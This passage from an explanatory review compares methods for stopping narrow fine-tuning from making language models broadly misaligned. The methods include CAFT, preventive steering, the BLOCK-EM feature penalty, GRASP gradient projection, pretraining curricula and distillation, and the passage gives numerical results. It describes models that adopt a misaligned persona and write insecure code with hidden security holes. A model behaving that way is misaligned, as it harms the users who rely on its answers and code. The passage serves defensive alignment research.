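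In Nadaf's experiment, deleting persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while deleting them only after training removed about 36% of it.

### Adding or subtracting the concept

Pushing the model away from the unwanted concept during training can make it show the concept more strongly afterwards. Suppose the model can fit the training data only if the activation's component along v reaches 1. The weights supply an amount c, and the developer adds a fixed amount s during training, so training continues until c + s = 1. If the developer pushes away from the concept with s = −2, the weights learn c = 3. When the developer removes the push after training, the model shows the concept three times as strongly as it would have without any intervention. If the developer instead adds the concept during training, with s = 1, the weights learn c = 0.

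Drake and Eberstadt saw the harmful version of this effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from a misaligned persona. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from 24% to 50% in the smaller one. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate.

Adding the unwanted concept during training is called preventive steering. It resembles inoculation prompting but uses a vector instead of an instruction. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced broad misalignment by an average of 96.6% across four harmful datasets. It did much worse in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91% but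 training with a strong "evil" vector lowered it to 38%.

A tighter limit on the weight update isn't necessarily safer either. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the larger model on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after training all the weights. They suggest that adopting the persona is an easy way to fit the data when training can change the weights only in limited ways, and that training all the weights can fit the data without it. The two methods also used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

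### Penalising selected features

A penalty can discourage a feature without deleting it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 that could produce misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in the misaligned one (or the reverse, for features that misalignment had weakened). They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

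λ × max(0, z(new) − z(original))²,

where z is the feature's activation and λ sets the penalty's strength. If a feature rises from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If it falls from 2 to 1, there is no penalty.

The features found with financial advice also worked when the training data contained bad advice about health, law, careers and other subjects. Across six subjects, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93%, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

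When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. A new search in the penalised layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and penalising these as well as the original features kept misalignment lower. The model had probably found another way to represent much the same behaviour.

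### GRASP: blocking the largest shared change

These methods need a description of the unwanted behaviour or labelled examples of it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who wrote the speaker account as a mixture of personas, developed a method called GRASP that needs neither. The developer first runs an ordinary LoRA fine-tune and examines how each weight matrix changed. Any such change can be written as a sum of parts of the form

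σ u vᵀ,

where each part reads the matrix's input along a direction v and writes to its output along a direction u, with strength σ. The developer records u and v for the strongest part of each matrix's change and discards the trial model. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the same data, subtracting the recorded part from every gradient.

Suppose the trial run changes a matrix with two inputs and two outputs by

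ΔW = [3, 0.8; 4, −0.6],

with a semicolon between the rows. This is the sum of two parts. The first has σ = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0), and the second has σ = 1, u = (0.8, −0.6) and v = (0, 1). GRASP blocks the first. If the second run produces the gradient G = [2, 1; 1, 1], its component along the blocked part is

uᵀGv = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

GRASP subtracts 2uvᵀ, which is [1.2, 0; 1.6, 0], and trains with the remainder, [0.8, 1; −0.6, 1]. The remainder has no component along the blocked part, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

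GRASP preserves what the original model had learned along the blocked part of the matrix. If the original matrix had a component of 2 there and the trial run raised it to 7, the second run leaves it at 2. A model could therefore still use what it had learned about French to read a French question, whereas CAFT deletes the concept throughout training, even where the task needs it.

The usual optimiser rescales gradients before applying them, so some of the blocked change can still reach the weights. In one experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that the size of the blocked part averaged 72% of the size of the whole weight change in the trial run and 1.5% in the second run.

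### Why the largest change might be the unwanted one

GRASP relies on three assumptions. First, the unwanted feature pushes a given matrix in the same direction in every example, and only the size of the push varies. Second, the wanted task is complex, so its average push is about equally strong in many directions. Third, the unwanted feature is surprising, meaning its average push is much larger than the task's average push and the noise left after averaging over the examples.

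As with inoculation prompting, surprise matters because unlikely answers get the largest push. A pretrained model already expects programmers to write working code, but it doesn't expect every one of them to hide a security hole. In an invented example, the model initially gives a probability of 1% to the choices that reveal a saboteur and 50% to the choices that the coding task requires. The pushes are then 0.99 and 0.5. Over 300 examples, the saboteur's pushes add up to 297 in one direction. If the task has ten equally common subtopics, each with its own direction, the push for each subtopic adds up to only 30 × 0.5 = 15. (This ignores the fact that the pushes shrink as the model learns.)

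Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest part of the weight change approximately matches the unwanted feature:

|u · u*| × |v · v*| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − noise.

Here u* and v* are the unwanted feature's true directions, a is the average size of its push, m is the size of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions in the task. A perfect match would give 1. In the invented example, the average task push is 15/300 = 0.05 in each of ten directions, so m is 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16. The bound is then about 0.90, ignoring noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

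According to a second theorem, GRASP removes nearly all of the unwanted push and at most about 1/√r of the task's average push, where r is the number of directions in the task. This limit is 10% for a task with 100 directions and 50% for a task with four, so GRASP is better suited to broad tasks.

### Results on code, medicine and politics

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code. They counted its misaligned answers to eight standard questions and measured how often it wrote insecure code on new tasks. The CAFT figures come from Casademunt and colleagues' experiments. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

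| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| GRASP with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

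After three epochs, GRASP had kept about 97% of the increase in insecure code that ordinary fine-tuning produced, compared with 83 to 88% for CAFT. Blocking the labelled direction, which came from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers, worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned in the second, much as it did with the penalty on selected features. The standard questions can't rule out misalignment that appears only on code-related prompts, as it sometimes does in inoculated models.

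Nadaf also blocked persona directions in the weight gradient, using directions taken from the original model's activations. This had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7% for ordinary training. GRASP may have succeeded because it takes its directions from the weight change itself, and the weight changes that install a persona may differ considerably from the activations that express it. When Nadaf instead blocked directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models, a measure of broad misalignment fell, but so did the model's ability to portray a harmful character on request.

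Nadaf found that implied intent had a small effect at the first training step, which also fits poorly with GRASP's surprise assumption. But Nadaf measured only the push towards misaligned answers, and in a different model, so the result doesn't directly contradict the assumption.

In the second experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Ordinary training produced 2.7% misaligned answers and GRASP produced 0.5%, while both models scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the medical data. A version of CAFT using GRASP's directions left more misalignment than GRASP, at 1.3%, but scored higher on the medical task, at 2.85. Deleting the directions only after training, when the model answered, lowered misalignment to 0.3%, but also lowered the medical score to 1.18 and caused more refusals. The rates for ordinary training and GRASP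 represent only about 20 and 5 answers out of 800, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The third dataset contained 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70% leaned right and the rest were neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on subjects such as immigration and gun control from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it only to 0.397. The model trained with GRASP also gave more substantial financial advice, scoring 0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77 for the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

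But the original model had scored 1.69 on financial advice, so both kinds of fine-tuning made it worse at the intended task. GRASP might have done better on both measures only because it undid part of a harmful fine-tune. Blocking an equally large but unrelated part of the weight change would test this.

### When the unwanted feature isn't dominant

GRASP needs a trial run to diagnose a problem, and it always finds a strongest part, whether or not that part is unwanted. If the two strengths in the matrix example were swapped, GRASP would block the wanted feature and leave the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem gives no useful guarantee when the unwanted feature isn't dominant, but the algorithm would still remove something.

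A developer can check whether the strongest part stands out from the others. On average, it was 2.3 times as strong as the next strongest in the medical experiment and 2.8 times as strong in the political one. Such a gap shows that one direction dominates, but someone still has to judge whether that direction represents the unwanted feature.

The chemist's answers violate the second assumption if the developer wants the model to learn the era. All 300 answers are both French and Victorian, so both features consistently influence the weight update, and the strongest part may combine them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend GRASP to several directions at once, but this identifies only the space they span. Finding nationality within that space would require labels or some other information. GRASP would suit the chemist data better if the developer wanted the model to learn many different chemistry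 facts without any of the French Victorian persona.

### Preparing the model before fine-tuning

Before they have the fine-tuning data, developers could also make a model easier to fine-tune selectively. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the pretraining data affects how selectively a model can be fine-tuned. They trained small two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string, with four solved examples in each sequence to show which task applied. One curriculum mixed the two tasks equally throughout, while the other began with 90% of the data from one task and gradually moved to an equal mix.

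All 100 networks trained with the imbalanced curriculum learned to do both tasks on new sequences, compared with 22 of 100 trained with the balanced one. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task. Those trained with the balanced curriculum often refused the other task too, especially early in fine-tuning, while those trained with the imbalanced one rarely did.

The networks' internal structure helps explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, the balanced networks got much worse at both tasks. In the imbalanced networks, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. Separate mechanisms let fine-tuning change one task without changing the other. In the two-weight model of reach, separate mechanisms would correspond to prompts that have less in common.

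A second experiment used short artificial profiles governed by rules, such as "Bob is a builder". Both curricula included profiles that broke the rules, but the imbalanced one started with few and added more over time. After fine-tuning on only correct profiles, networks from both curricula rarely broke the rules in free text. When a prompt specifically tested a rule, networks from the imbalanced curriculum broke it less often.

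Nobody knows whether these results extend to large language models, which learn far more tasks at once. In the copying experiment, 10% of the fine-tuning sequences also showed the task the network should keep doing. They were counterexamples to the rule "refuse everything", so the data wasn't perfectly confounded.

Another approach starts with a finished chat model and weakens the link between narrow and broad misalignment. In 2026, one researcher tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each round, the researcher trained a new LoRA adapter on bad medical advice, then froze it and trained the underlying model to answer unrelated prompts as the original model would, both with and without the adapter attached. This second step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

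After five rounds, the researcher fine-tuned the prepared model on three kinds of bad advice and compared it with the original model fine-tuned in the same way:

| Training data | Broad misalignment | Bad advice on the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Finance | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

The medical result could partly reflect weaker learning, since the model also gave less bad advice on the training topic. The finance and sports results are better evidence, because the prepared model learned the narrow behaviour just as well and the distillation had used neither dataset. However, about half of the broad misalignment remained, and possible side effects on other traits are untested.

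### Labels, computing costs and lost performance

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra training | Effect on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Directions labelled as unwanted | A trial fine-tune | Insecure code at 85–87%, compared with 94% |
| Penalty on selected features | A sparse autoencoder and tests for the unwanted behaviour | A trial fine-tune and a search for features | About 4% lower on average |
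| Preventive steering | A description of the unwanted trait | Less than one GPU-hour to find the vector | From almost none to a large loss |
| GRASP | An unwanted feature that dominates the weight change | A trial fine-tune | Insecure code at 92%, compared with 94% |
| Imbalanced curriculum | Control over the order of pretraining data | A new pretraining run | Tested only on small networks |
| Repeated distillation | Data that bring out the unwanted trait | Five rounds, done once per model | Lower on medicine, unchanged on finance and sports |

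Penalising any difference from the original model requires no labels and little extra computing, but it can prevent useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues applied such a penalty on the training data itself, whereas persona-preserving regularization applies it only when the training prompt is absent. When they trained a model on arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model stayed at 0 to 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

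Adding data may be simpler if the developer can do so. Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary chat examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of these examples to the four harmful datasets reduced broad misalignment by 94.3% on average, and the models still fully learned the narrow behaviour. Selecting the examples requires a few misaligned models, but these don't have to be trained on the new dataset. Examples chosen using models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice also reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code.
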